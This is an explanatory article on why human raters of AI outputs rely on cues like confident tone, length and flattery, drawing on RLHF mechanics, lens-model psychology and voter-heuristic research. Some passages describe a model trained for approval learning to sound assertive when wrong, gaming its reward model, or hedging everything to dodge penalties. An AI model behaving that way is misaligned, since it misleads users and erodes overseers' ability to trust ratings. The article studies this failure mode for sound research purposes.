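# Reliability of heuristic cues in human feedback on AI outputs

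## How ratings become a reward, and what raters cannot check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. Raters, who may be crowdworkers, experts or ordinary users, compare answers. Developers train a second model to predict those comparisons, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The method grew out of research on tasks whose goal is hard to write as a formula. It depends on raters being able to tell a better answer from a worse one. Often they can, but checking an answer about medicine, law or code may take more time or knowledge than a rater has. The rater then relies on features that are easy to see, such as a confident tone, smooth prose, length or a list of sources.

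Suppose someone who takes low-dose aspirin daily to protect their heart asks whether it matters when they take ibuprofen. One answer reads, "No. The two drugs act independently, so take them whenever you like." The other reads, "It probably does. Ibuprofen taken shortly before aspirin can weaken its protective effect, so I would check the timing with a pharmacist." The second answer is right. A rater with three minutes and no training in pharmacology can immediately see that the first answer is direct and the second hedges. Finding out which is true would take most of the three minutes, and the rater might not try.

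### From comparisons to a trained model

Before collecting ratings, developers fine-tune a text-predicting model on example answers so that it replies to questions instead of continuing them. The training method for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, became the standard. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), OpenAI used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for raters' comparisons and 31,000 for the final training.

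Developers collect comparisons by having a model write two or more answers to the same prompt and asking a rater to mark which is better. Some interfaces use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie, but the developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training on it. A hurried guess and an expert's considered verdict can therefore enter the dataset as identical records. A win also does not mean that the answer is correct. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

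The next step turns wins and losses into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and makes the probability that a rater prefers A to B depend on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If 73 of 100 raters choose the assertive answer about ibuprofen, the best-fitting scores are about one point apart, because 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is 0.73. Scores of 1 and 0 fit exactly as well as 7 and 6, since comparisons only give information about differences. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so the 27 raters who disagreed count as noise around a real difference in strength, even though they chose correctly.

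Developers rarely have 100 ratings of one pair, so they need a way to score answers no rater has seen. They use a reward model, which is typically a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers raters chose score above the ones they rejected. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) work through a simplified version in which the score is a weighted sum of features of the text. Fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences in features between the chosen and rejected answers. If raters tend to choose assertive answers, for whatever reason, and the other features don't account for those choices, assertiveness receives a positive weight, which the reward model applies to every later answer on every topic.

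Last comes the training of the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the kinds of answer that scored well. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, training maximises

average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where x is a prompt, y a response, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it began. A large τ holds it close. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect and a policy free to chase its score will find the imperfections. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, a method with the name direct preference optimisation, but the raters' choices remain the source of the signal.

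### Quality, approval and reward

RLHF thus involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. True quality is what the developers want, which for the ibuprofen question is mainly a correct answer. Approval is a rater's judgement that an answer is correct or better. The learned reward is the reward model's prediction of approval, and is the only one of the three used to train the policy.

The gap between reward and approval is a statistical problem, and more comparisons or a better reward model will usually narrow it. More comparisons of the same sort will not narrow the gap between approval and quality. If three in four raters prefer an assertive wrong answer, a million ratings will only measure that preference more precisely. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) treat reward models as targets for optimisation rather than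 accurate representations of human values. They also note that RLHF inherited from earlier fields the assumption that a higher reward score means better behaviour. That assumption is fairly safe in control engineering, where a reward might measure a machine's energy use, but with ratings it holds only to the extent that approval follows quality.

Raters sometimes do prefer the better answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. When asked who the president of South Africa was, an older model replied only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should verify the answer. The rater preferred GPT-4's reply. Many people know this fact or could look it up in seconds, so this comparison is much easier than the one about ibuprofen. Still, this single choice reveals little about why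 the rater preferred GPT-4's reply, which was longer and more courteous as well as correct.

### Cues, and what they are worth

A cue, here, is an easily seen feature of an output that a rater uses as a sign of a quality that is hard to check. The standard account of how people judge by cues is the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) describe for the Brunswik Society in *Brunswik's Lens Model*. A person who wants to know something they cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather, infers it from signs they can observe, such as today's temperature. The signs act like a lens between the person and the thing being judged. Brunswik called the strength of a cue's relation to the truth its ecological validity. The strength of its relation to the person's judgement is called cue utilisation.

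Cue validity is how well a cue predicts the quality in question in a given set of outputs. Cue reliance is how strongly raters' judgements follow the cue, whatever its validity. The two may match, but they don't have to, as *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* points out with the example of guessing a stranger's age. Researchers commonly estimate them with two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the truth and the other predicting the judgement. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* writes out both. A cue with a large weight in the judgement regression and none in the truth regression is misleading the judge.

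Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinicians in 1955. Ten psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared their estimates with the patients' scores on an ordinary IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, so the cues were of some use but left much of the variation in scores unexplained.

Such a correlation between judgement and truth, which the literature calls achievement, can be split into parts. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, use the equation

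achievement ≈ G × Re × Rs

leaving out a remainder that is usually small. Re is how well the available cues, taken together, can predict the truth. Rs is how consistently the judge uses the cues, and G is how well the judge's weighting of them matches the weighting that would predict best. For ratings of AI outputs, Re deserves the closest look. If everything a rater can see in three minutes correlates at 0.3 with correctness, then a perfectly consistent rater with ideal weights reaches about 0.3, and coaching will not take anyone much higher. Expertise does not lift that ceiling unless it gives the rater better cues. One study in the meta-analysis had three pathologists grade the severity of Hodgkin's disease on 193 biopsy slides, and their grades correlated with the patients' months of survival at −0.001. At the other extreme, students who forecast sales from past figures reached 0.98.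 Achievement depends heavily on the task.

A cue's validity can also change without the rater noticing when the source of the texts changes. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), people judged whether health advice was written by a human or an AI. The AI-written diabetes advice contained features that ordinarily indicate a human author, and readers misjudged who had written it.

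### Agreement between raters is not accuracy

People who collect ratings often check them by measuring how much raters agree, using statistics such as Cohen's kappa that correct for chance agreement. Low agreement on a factual question means that some raters must be wrong. High agreement may mean that the raters are all detecting the truth, or that they are all following the same cue.

*Visual cues that predict intuitive risk perception in the case of HIV* reports that participants agreed on which people looked likely to carry HIV. The researchers were studying impressions, so they left actual HIV status out of the analysis. This agreement therefore does not show whether the impressions were accurate.

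*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) compared people's judgements with the truth. Participants read self-descriptions and judged which ones an AI system had written. Across three social contexts, with thousands of judgements in each, they did little better than chance, and neither payment for correct answers nor feedback after each judgement helped. They relied on recognisable features of the text, but interpreted only nonsense, repetition and conversational words correctly. The other features were unrelated to the real source or indicated the opposite one. The researchers then had AI systems write profiles to match participants' shared beliefs about human writing, and participants rated these as human more often than profiles written by people.

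A majority vote does not correct an error that raters share. The usual argument for majority voting, Condorcet's jury theorem, requires each voter to be right more often than not and the voters' errors to be independent. On the ibuprofen question, a single rater has a 27% chance of choosing correctly, and a majority of five such raters, voting independently, has about a 13% chance. The only way to detect the error is to compare the ratings with labels from someone or something able to verify the answers.

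### What the ratings are for

How much this matters depends on what role the ratings play. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system behaves. The table sets out these roles and lists the two kinds of evidence separately.

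| Role of the ratings | A question that fits | Example | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer fits company policy best? | Excited or neutral tone | Noise around the designers' view |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this true? | A medication dose | Some raters are wrong |
| Evidence about community views | Would most people find this offensive? | Offensive words from popular songs | A real spread of opinion |
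| Authority | As a representative, how would you weigh these values? | Whether to take a stance on a disputed election | A conflict to settle fairly |

Misleading cues do the most damage when ratings are used as evidence about facts. A rating is evidence that an answer is correct only if raters approve correct answers more often than incorrect ones. If they approve 73% of assertive answers, whether true or false, their ratings don't help identify which of those answers are true. This problem is less serious when ratings stand in for the designers' own judgment, because designers can overrule ratings they disagree with. It also doesn't arise when a choice counts because of who made it, since there is then no outside fact to get wrong.

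Coyne accepts agreement between raters as a fitting check for ratings of this kind because it suggests they are converging on a real standard. For the reasons above, this gives agreement too much weight when raters cannot verify the answers. His advice to choose raters with domain expertise for factual questions is more useful here, and it would exclude the rater with three minutes and no knowledge of pharmacology.

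Real projects mix these roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This treats raters as extensions of the researchers' own judgment. But the researchers also told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and truthfulness is a matter of fact. A rater could reasonably wonder whether to report what is true or what OpenAI would say. Agreement with a researcher's label can establish whether an answer is true only if the researcher checked it.

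People often want a good tone and clear prose for their own sake, so a preference for them isn't always a shortcut for judging correctness. Lambert's textbook gives the example of a user panicking about tomorrow's presentation. A blunt reply and a warm one may contain much the same advice, but the warm one is better because the user also needs warmth. One way to tell the difference is to imagine that the rater already knows whether each answer is correct. Any preference for clear prose that would remain is for clarity itself, and the rest came from using clarity to guess at correctness. A preference for confidence would disappear more often than one for clarity, since few people would want a firm tone in an answer they knew was wrong.

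### Where human ratings enter training in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. In mathematics and code, developers increasingly reward a model when a program confirms its answer. They can also use these checks to build comparisons, by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. AI judges supply other comparisons. They cost much less than people, and Coyne cites early studies in which models trained on AI feedback did at least as well on benchmarks as models trained on human ratings. People still write the principles or instructions that these judges apply.

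Human comparisons are still used alongside these. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular models, and many applications also collect votes from users during ordinary use. Nobody outside the companies knows the proportion of human to AI comparisons used to train the latest models. Published recipes do combine different kinds of reward. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model, used both program-checked problems and reward models for general preferences. Questions like the one about ibuprofen are left to the preference models, because there is no stored answer for a program to check against.

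## When an information shortcut supports a sound judgement

A voter facing a ballot measure on insurance law often has to rely on cues, as does a rater choosing between two answers about ibuprofen. Political scientists call these cues information shortcuts, or heuristics, and have argued for more than thirty years about when they let badly informed people choose well.

In *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, the political scientist Arthur Lupia (2004) counts a voter as competent at a choice between two options if she makes the same choice she would have made with more information. By the same standard, a competent rater gives the verdict she would have given after checking the answer, no matter how she reached it. Lupia and his co-author Mathew McCubbins, quoted in Newswise (1998), say that a reasoned choice requires the ability to predict the consequences of one's actions, which is a lower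 bar than full information.

### Five insurance measures in California

In November 1988 Californians voted on five competing measures to reform car insurance. Premiums were high and rising, the legislature was deadlocked, and the campaigns spent over $80 million. The measures differed on technical points such as no-fault cover and limits on lawyers' fees, and they didn't divide along party lines. But voters could find out who supported each one. As the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*, the insurance industry sponsored two measures, trial lawyers backed one, a dissident insurer sponsored another, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader supported the fifth.

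Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used an exit poll of Los Angeles voters to test whether this knowledge could replace knowledge of the measures themselves. The poll asked voters which measures would enact each of four policies, how they had voted, and what they knew about interested groups' positions. The best-informed group in his comparison scored well on the policy questions and also knew the insurance industry's position. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between that group's vote and the votes of people who scored badly.

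| Measure | Backer | Low knowledge, position unknown | Low knowledge, position known | Position unknown, rescored | Position known, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | 27.8 | 0.5 | 31.5 | 8.4 |
| 101 | Dissident insurer | 7.7 | 2.4 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| 103 | Nader | 49.4 | 0.6 | 35.8 | 3.4 |
| 104 | Insurance industry | 17.8 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 |
| 106 | Insurance industry | 34.8 | 2.0 | 35.2 | 8.4 |

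On Nader's measure, poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position were less than one point away from the best-informed group, while those who didn't know it were 49 points away.

These figures make the shortcut look somewhat better than it is, because the original knowledge scale gave points for leaving wrong options blank. Someone filling in the form at random had an almost even chance of being placed in the high-knowledge group. The last two columns show the same answers rescored, with a point for each correct choice, a point off for each wrong one and nothing for a blank. With this scoring, voters who knew the industry's position are 3 to 8 points from the best-informed group, still much closer than voters who didn't know it.

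Even after rescoring, some of the resemblance between the two groups may come from a shared cue. The best-informed voters also knew the insurers' position, so both groups would have voted alike if they had simply opposed whatever the insurers wanted. Under the original scoring, voters who scored well on policy but didn't know the insurers' position were 26 points away from the benchmark on Proposition 106. The shared cue did not necessarily lead either group to the better choice.

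Lupia claimed less than many readers took from the study. His doctoral thesis, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), combined a mathematical model with surveys and laboratory experiments. He concluded that voters can do without full information only if they can take cues from enough credible participants. Otherwise, even rational voters may vote for the outcome they like least, and wealthy interests can manipulate the result.

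### When a listener should believe a speaker

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and McCubbins model what makes a speaker credible. The speaker tells a listener whether an option is better or worse for her than the alternative, and he is free to lie. She doesn't know whether he has the relevant information or whether the choice that benefits her would also benefit him. Let k be the probability she assigns to him being knowledgeable and c the probability she assigns to them having common interests.

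The informative equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by abandoning, has the listener believing the speaker. Knowledgeable speakers with common interests tell her the truth, and those with conflicting interests lie. Lupia proves that this equilibrium exists only if c is above 0.5 and k is above zero. A simple case shows why. Suppose the two options start out equally likely to be better, and a speaker who doesn't know the answer picks one at random. Then

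chance that the advice is right = k × c + (1 − k) × 0.5

If the speaker certainly knows the answer and has an 80% chance of sharing the listener's interests, his advice is right 80% of the time. If he has only a 50% chance of knowing the answer, that figure falls to 65%. Either a 50% chance of shared interests or no chance of knowing the answer is enough to make his advice no better than a coin toss.

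The listener's prior belief matters too. If she is already 95% sure that an option is better, and a speaker whose advice is right 80% of the time says it is worse, she should lower her confidence to about 83% but still choose that option.

Outside forces can make up for doubts about a speaker's motives. Lupia and McCubbins analyse three: verification, penalties for lying and observable costly effort. In their model, verification replaces the speaker's statement with the truth some fraction of the time. If each statement has a 90% chance of being corrected, the listener gets the right answer nine times in ten even from a speaker who always lies. With a penalty, a speaker whose interests oppose the listener's will tell the truth if he would lose more than he gains by lying. Both forces operate in court, where jurors often believe witnesses they have never met because lawyers can expose false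 testimony in cross-examination and the state can prosecute perjury.

Costly effort is evidence that a speaker cares about the outcome. Burnett and McCubbins (2013), in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common nor Wisdom*, describe a Californian vote on a tobacco tax in which Lance Armstrong's cancer charity gave $1.5 million in support and the tobacco company RJ Reynolds spent over $11 million against. The spending showed that both groups cared strongly about the result, but a voter still had to know whose interests resembled her own.

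### Being persuaded and being informed

A listener will follow a speaker's advice if she thinks he is knowledgeable and shares her interests. The advice improves her choice only if she is right, or if outside forces make the advice reliable anyway.

Lupia and McCubbins used coin-toss experiments to separate persuasion from reasoned choice. One participant, the voter, earned a dollar for each toss she predicted correctly. Another, the advisor, told her "heads" or "tails". In some trials the advisor earned money when the voter was right, and in others when she was wrong. Hidden die rolls could determine both his interests and whether he knew the result. The researchers counted it as persuasion if the voter followed the advice, and as reasoned choice if she predicted the toss correctly. Their theory predicted both when the penalty for lying or the chance of verification was high enough. For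 other trials it predicted only persuasion. A voter who reasonably thinks the advisor is probably on her side will follow his advice, and will lose money whenever the die has made him an opponent.

They also ran a telephone survey of 1,464 respondents on whether the United States should spend money on building more prisons. Some respondents heard that a talk-show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed the idea, and a fifth heard no host's view. Respondents then said how much they thought the host knew and how often they agreed with him. According to Lupia, these perceptions explain a speaker's influence better than shared ideology does. But prison spending has no answer key, so the survey could only measure persuasion. Approval ratings have the same limitation without checked labels, meaning verdicts from a person or program able to verify the answers.

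### Where shortcuts have misled voters

While campaigning for president, Gerald Ford tried to eat a tamale without removing its cornhusk wrapper. Samuel Popkin, a political scientist who defends shortcuts, thought that familiarity with a voter's culture was an obvious and easy test of whether a candidate could relate to her concerns. Larry Bartels, in *How smart is the American voter?*, agrees that the test was easy but questions its reliability. Would Mexican American voters have been right to infer that Ford was less sensitive to their concerns than Ronald Reagan? "I have no idea, and neither does Popkin," he writes. In the vocabulary of ratings, Bartels was asking about the validity of a cue that Popkin had described voters relying on.

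Bartels had looked for a more general answer in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), a study of the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated how each voter would have voted if fully informed, using the choices of better-informed voters with similar social and demographic characteristics. If shortcuts fully made up for missing information, the estimated and actual votes would match. Individual voters' probability of supporting a candidate differed by about ten percentage points on average. These errors partly cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters. The estimates assume that people who resemble each other in age, income and so on would vote alike if they were equally informed. Even so, the incumbents' gain suggests that voters shared some of their errors.

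In *Reconsidering the Rational Public* (2000), James Kuklinski and Paul Quirk object to the way political scientists adopted the idea of heuristics. Psychologists had studied heuristics largely as a source of systematic error, but many political scientists took up the idea that heuristics save effort and paid less attention to the errors. Kuklinski and Quirk argue that people often use shortcuts automatically, without asking whether they suit the case. For example, knowing a senator's party helps citizens guess how the senator voted when the senator follows the party line, but misleads them when the senator votes with the other side.

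Richard Lau and David Redlawsk tested who benefits from shortcuts in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* (2001). Participants followed a mock presidential campaign on a computer and chose which pieces of information to open, so the researchers could observe their use of cues such as party, ideology and endorsements. A vote counted as "correct" if it matched the choice the participant would have made with full information. Almost everyone used shortcuts at times. Shortcuts generally made politically knowledgeable participants more likely to vote correctly and novices less likely. A plausible explanation is that shortcuts take knowledge to use, since a lobby group's endorsement is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the group wants.

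Other laboratory evidence is more favourable to novices. Burnett and McCubbins cite experiments in which uninformed people who learned of an endorsement often did better than more knowledgeable people. Cheryl Boudreau's experiments of this kind used maths problems, which have a right answer, and set the endorser's incentives with measures such as a $15 penalty for lying. Participants don't need background knowledge to decide whether to trust the endorser, because the experimenter has given them a reason. Voters and people rating a chatbot have to find a reason themselves.

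A study in San Diego raises doubt about the benchmark that much of this research uses. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 people leaving polling places in November 2008. One measure on the ballot, Proposition 7, would have required utilities to generate half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. The interviewers asked people whether they favoured a large increase in renewable energy even at higher prices, and about eight minutes later asked how they had voted. As in Lupia's poll, voters who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted much like those who knew facts about it. But neither group voted in line with their stated preferences more often than people who knew nothing about the measure.

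About 26% of the sample voted against their stated preference. The share was 36% among supporters of renewable energy and 12.5% among opponents, perhaps because people tend to vote "no" on a measure they find confusing. Some of these votes may not have been mistakes, since a person can support renewable energy but think a particular law is badly designed. The study still shows that the usefulness of imitating better-informed people depends on how good those people's judgement is.

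Voters also use endorsements less often than Lupia's result might suggest. Burnett and McCubbins surveyed more than 2,200 people about three ballot measures in North Carolina and California in 2012. Endorsements had a statistically significant effect in only seven of their fifteen tests, though in some of those seven they changed the probability of a given vote by as much as 50%. One obstacle was that any group can adopt a reassuring name, and groups often chose names that hid their real interests. In 1988, insurers had similarly paid for campaigns through organisations that appeared to side with consumers.

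### A hundred answers

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a simple rule is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it, so a rule that sometimes fails isn't irrational in general. They call this view ecological rationality. In their best-known example, they asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. A little under two-thirds of the Americans chose San Diego, the right answer at the time. So did all the Germans, many of whom had never heard of San Antonio. Those students could choose the city they recognised, a rule that works because large cities appear in the news more often. The Americans couldn't use it because they knew both names. The rule would fail for a small town that a disaster had made famous.

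In this tradition, the validity of recognition is R / (R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong choices the rule produces when a person recognises only one of the two options. Calculating it requires counting the right and wrong choices in a particular environment, which Lau and Redlawsk's measure of correct voting makes possible for elections. *Toward a Procedurally Plausible Model of the Vote Choice*, a conference paper from the same line of research, questions the common assumption that voters should follow some rational procedure.

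Suppose a model writes 100 answers, and someone checks them all and finds that 60 are correct. Of the correct answers, 48 were assertive, as were 16 of the 40 wrong ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 48 | 16 | 75% |
| Hedged | 12 | 24 | 33% |

A rater who accepts every assertive answer and rejects every hedged one judges 72 of 100 answers correctly, accepting 48 correct answers and rejecting 24 wrong ones. If she accepted every answer, she would be right 60 times, so judging by tone gives her 12 more correct verdicts and takes almost no extra time. She still accepts 16 of the 40 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 40%.

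The cue also helps when she compares answers in pairs. If each pair has one correct and one wrong answer drawn at random from the table, only the correct one is assertive in 48% of pairs, only the wrong one is in 8%, and both have the same tone in the remaining 44%. If she prefers the assertive answer and guesses when the tone is the same, she picks the correct one 70% of the time.

These results depend on how hard the questions are. Suppose the model's habits stay the same, so that it is assertive in 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, but the share of correct answers, p, changes. Judging by tone then gives the right verdict with probability

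0.8 × p + 0.6 × (1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2 × p

If each answer is correct with probability p, a rater who accepts everything is right with probability p, and one who rejects everything is right with probability 1 − p. Judging by tone beats both only when p is between one-third and three-quarters. If the model answers only 20 of 100 difficult questions correctly, the rater would be right 64 times by tone and 80 times by rejecting everything. A cue that helps raters judge general-knowledge answers can therefore make their verdicts worse on specialist questions, even if the model writes in the same way.

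Whether a shortcut supports a sound judgement also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the 100 answers concern medicine doses, accepting a wrong one might be five times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. Judging by tone, the rater accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 12 correct ones. If rejecting a correct answer counts as one unit of harm, her mistakes add up to 92 units, whereas rejecting every answer would add up to 60. She is right more often by following tone than by rejecting everything, but someone who acted on her verdicts would be worse off.

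### A rater facing a model trained for approval

Lupia and McCubbins were writing about people, so applying their conditions to a language model is an inference by analogy. The analogy requires only that training rewards some outputs over others, much as the experimenters paid their advisors for some results over others, so the model doesn't need to have interests or intentions.

In the coin-toss experiments, the advisor's pay determined whether he and the voter had common interests, because it depended on whether she predicted correctly. Training on ratings is more like paying him whenever she follows his advice, whether or not it is correct. Such an advisor has no reason to harm her, but his only reason to be truthful is that the truth may persuade her more easily. He does best by reporting the coin accurately if she can look at it, and by sounding sure if she can't. By analogy, c will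 tend to be higher for questions that raters can check, such as simple arithmetic, than for the questions on which they most need help.

The knowledge condition is easier to meet, because current models can correctly answer many questions that raters cannot. But a model's knowledge varies from question to question, and the tone of its answers may not vary with it. A voter needed to learn only once that Nader knew about consumer issues, whereas a rater would have to learn which subjects a model is reliable on, and do so again for each new version.

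Spot checks are the counterpart of verification, but they have to be frequent to change what the policy learns. Suppose, as in the ibuprofen example, that raters choose the assertive wrong answer 73% of the time, and a pharmacist replaces a random share v of their choices with the correct one. The wrong answer is then chosen in 0.73 × (1 − v) of the comparisons. If v is 5%, that is still 69%, so a reward model fitted to this pair will give the wrong answer the higher score. The correct answer is chosen more often only when the pharmacist replaces more than about 32% of the choices. Checking 5% is still worthwhile for finding out that the raters are wrong, provided that someone acts on the finding.

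A large enough penalty for false answers could compensate for rare checks. If a false but assertive answer gains one point of reward when nobody checks it, and checks catch 5% of such answers, the penalty has to exceed 19 points for the answer to lose reward on average. Ordinary comparisons can't represent a penalty of this size because the Bradley-Terry model treats every loss alike, so developers would have to build it into the reward separately. They would also have to watch for hedging, since a policy can avoid the penalty by hedging everything, including what it gets right.

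Assertiveness's greatest weakness as a cue is that a model can produce a firm tone just as easily when its answer is wrong. The wrong answer about ibuprofen was even shorter than the right one. The economist Michael Spence showed in his 1973 work on job-market signalling that a signal separates good candidates from bad ones only if it is harder for the bad ones to produce. Passing a test that the rater has written herself and kept hidden from the model meets this condition. A wrong program will seldom pass, so passing remains informative even after training has rewarded it, as long as the test covers what matters.

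When raters can't check the answers, therefore, none of these conditions gives them much reason to rely on assertiveness. In the 100-answer example, the cue was right 75% of the time because of how that model happened to write before it was trained on the ratings, and nothing in the setup would keep the cue that accurate.

### A checklist for judging a cue

A person who collects ratings, or has to decide whether to trust them, can put these questions to each cue.

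1. Is the cue supposed to indicate correctness, or do users want it for its own sake?
2. How often are outputs with the cue correct, and how often are outputs without it? Use checked labels from the same model and the same kind of question.
3. Does following the cue beat accepting everything and rejecting everything, once the cost of each kind of mistake is counted?
4. Is the cue harder to produce when the output is wrong? If it isn't, its validity can disappear as soon as training rewards it.
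5. How likely is it that someone will catch a wrong output that carries the cue, and does catching it change the reward?
6. Do the raters know enough to recognise cases where the cue doesn't apply?
7. Has the model, the subject matter or the difficulty of the questions changed since the last count? If so, count again.

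## Measuring how far ratings follow a cue

The share of assertive answers that are correct measures the cue's validity, but not how strongly raters rely on it. Measuring reliance takes four steps: changing the cue while holding the content fixed, obtaining checked labels for a sample of outputs, regressing raters' choices on the difference in the cue, and separating differences between models from differences between one model's responses. The last two steps also work on existing ratings.

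### Changing the cue and checking the answers

The most direct test of reliance is an experiment in which raters see the same answer with and without the cue, as when Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied assertiveness for *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024). For the ibuprofen question, a researcher could write the correct and the wrong answer in both an assertive and a hedged version, and show each of the four to a different group of 100 raters. Suppose this many raters in each group accepted the answer as correct:

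| | Assertive | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong answer | 70 | 50 |

An assertive tone raises approval by 20 points whether the answer is right or wrong, while being correct raises it by only 10. If raters are randomly assigned to versions, rewriting the answer in an assertive tone caused the 20-point increase.

If raters score confident and hedged versions of an answer differently, tone may not be the only cause. Replacing "it probably does" with "it does" also makes a stronger claim, and a pharmacist might accept the hedged claim but reject the confident one. Someone should therefore confirm that the two versions are equally accurate before raters see them. Rewritten answers can also differ from each other more than the answers a model normally writes, in which case the experiment will overstate how much the cue matters in ordinary ratings.

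Some features, such as personalisation, are impossible to change without also changing the content. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model answered each question twice, once with stored facts about the user and once without. When the instructions told the model to use these facts where relevant, people preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the other answer in 41.9%. When the instructions told it to use them whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. These figures measure the whole effect of personalisation, including any advice that changed because the model had the stored facts. They apply only to questions where those facts made a large difference, because the researchers selected 15 such questions out of 100 for each person.

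An experiment like this can't establish whether raters are wrong to follow a cue in the outputs they normally see. To find out, a researcher needs checked labels, which make it possible to fit the two regressions of the lens model and compare their weights. A researcher can also use the labels to estimate the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept. If raters accept 40 of 100 wrong answers, the estimate is 40%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. If one answer in five is wrong, the researcher has to check about 500 answers to find 100 wrong ones.

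The cue can also influence the experts who check the answers. An expert who reads a claim in its original confident prose may give it the benefit of the doubt, so it is safer to extract the claims and have the expert check those. The labels still cover only the questions the experts could check, so if they skip the hardest ones, raters will probably look more accurate than they are.

### Regressing choices on differences

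To estimate reliance from ordinary comparisons, a researcher scores both answers in each pair on the cue and on whatever else might influence the choice. A logistic regression then relates the choice to the differences:

log-odds(A chosen) = a + b × (cue in A − cue in B) + c × (content of A − content of B) + d × (length of A − length of B)

The constant a measures any tendency to favour the answer in position A. The coefficient b estimates how much the cue matters when two answers have the same content score and length. The odds ratio, exp(b), is the factor that multiplies the odds of winning for each unit of difference in the cue. When each person rates many pairs, a mixed-effects version of the regression accounts for differences between raters. Researchers have used this version to study citations.

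*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* contains a regression of this form with 12 features, such as the number of headings and the relevance of the stored facts. When fitted to some participants' choices, the regression correctly predicted 72.8% of other participants' choices on pairs where the person had called one answer "much better".

A feature can predict raters' choices without causing them, and b is only as trustworthy as the control for content. If better answers also tend to be more assertive, and the content score captures only half of the difference in quality, b will include part of the effect of the other half. Controls can also remove part of the cue's own effect. If an assertive answer is shorter because it contains no hedges, and raters like short answers, holding length fixed leaves that part out of b. Where checked labels exist, correctness is the best control for factual content,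 because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the text.

### Differences between models

Most large collections of ratings compare several models, and some models win more often for reasons unrelated to the cue. Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of comparisons regardless of which answer is more flattering, and X gives the more flattering answer in 80 of 100 comparisons. X wins 48 of those 80, and Y wins 8 of the 20 in which its answer is more flattering. The more flattering answer therefore wins 56 of the 100 comparisons, even though flattery has no effect on the ratings.

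Adding a term for the difference in overall strength between the two models, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, corrects this. The flattery coefficient then depends on whether X does better than usual against Y when X's answer is more flattering than usual. Here X wins 60% of the time whether or not it is, so the estimated effect is zero.

This correction can remove too much. If X flatters every user equally and wins votes by doing so, the regression attributes those votes to the strength term rather than to flattery. The "within-model" estimate therefore measures the effect of a model being more flattering than it normally is, which may be only part of flattery's effect on votes. The estimate also still comes from comparisons between different models. Pairs of answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt would measure the effect more directly.

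### Fifty thousand votes

HUMAINE, an ongoing study by the participant-recruitment company Prolific, applies the third and fourth steps on a large scale. People in the UK and US choose a topic and send each message to two anonymous models. After at least three turns, they pick an overall winner or declare a tie. They also compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models, collected up to June 2026. The feature analysis uses the 49,383 votes that have scores for the content of the conversations.

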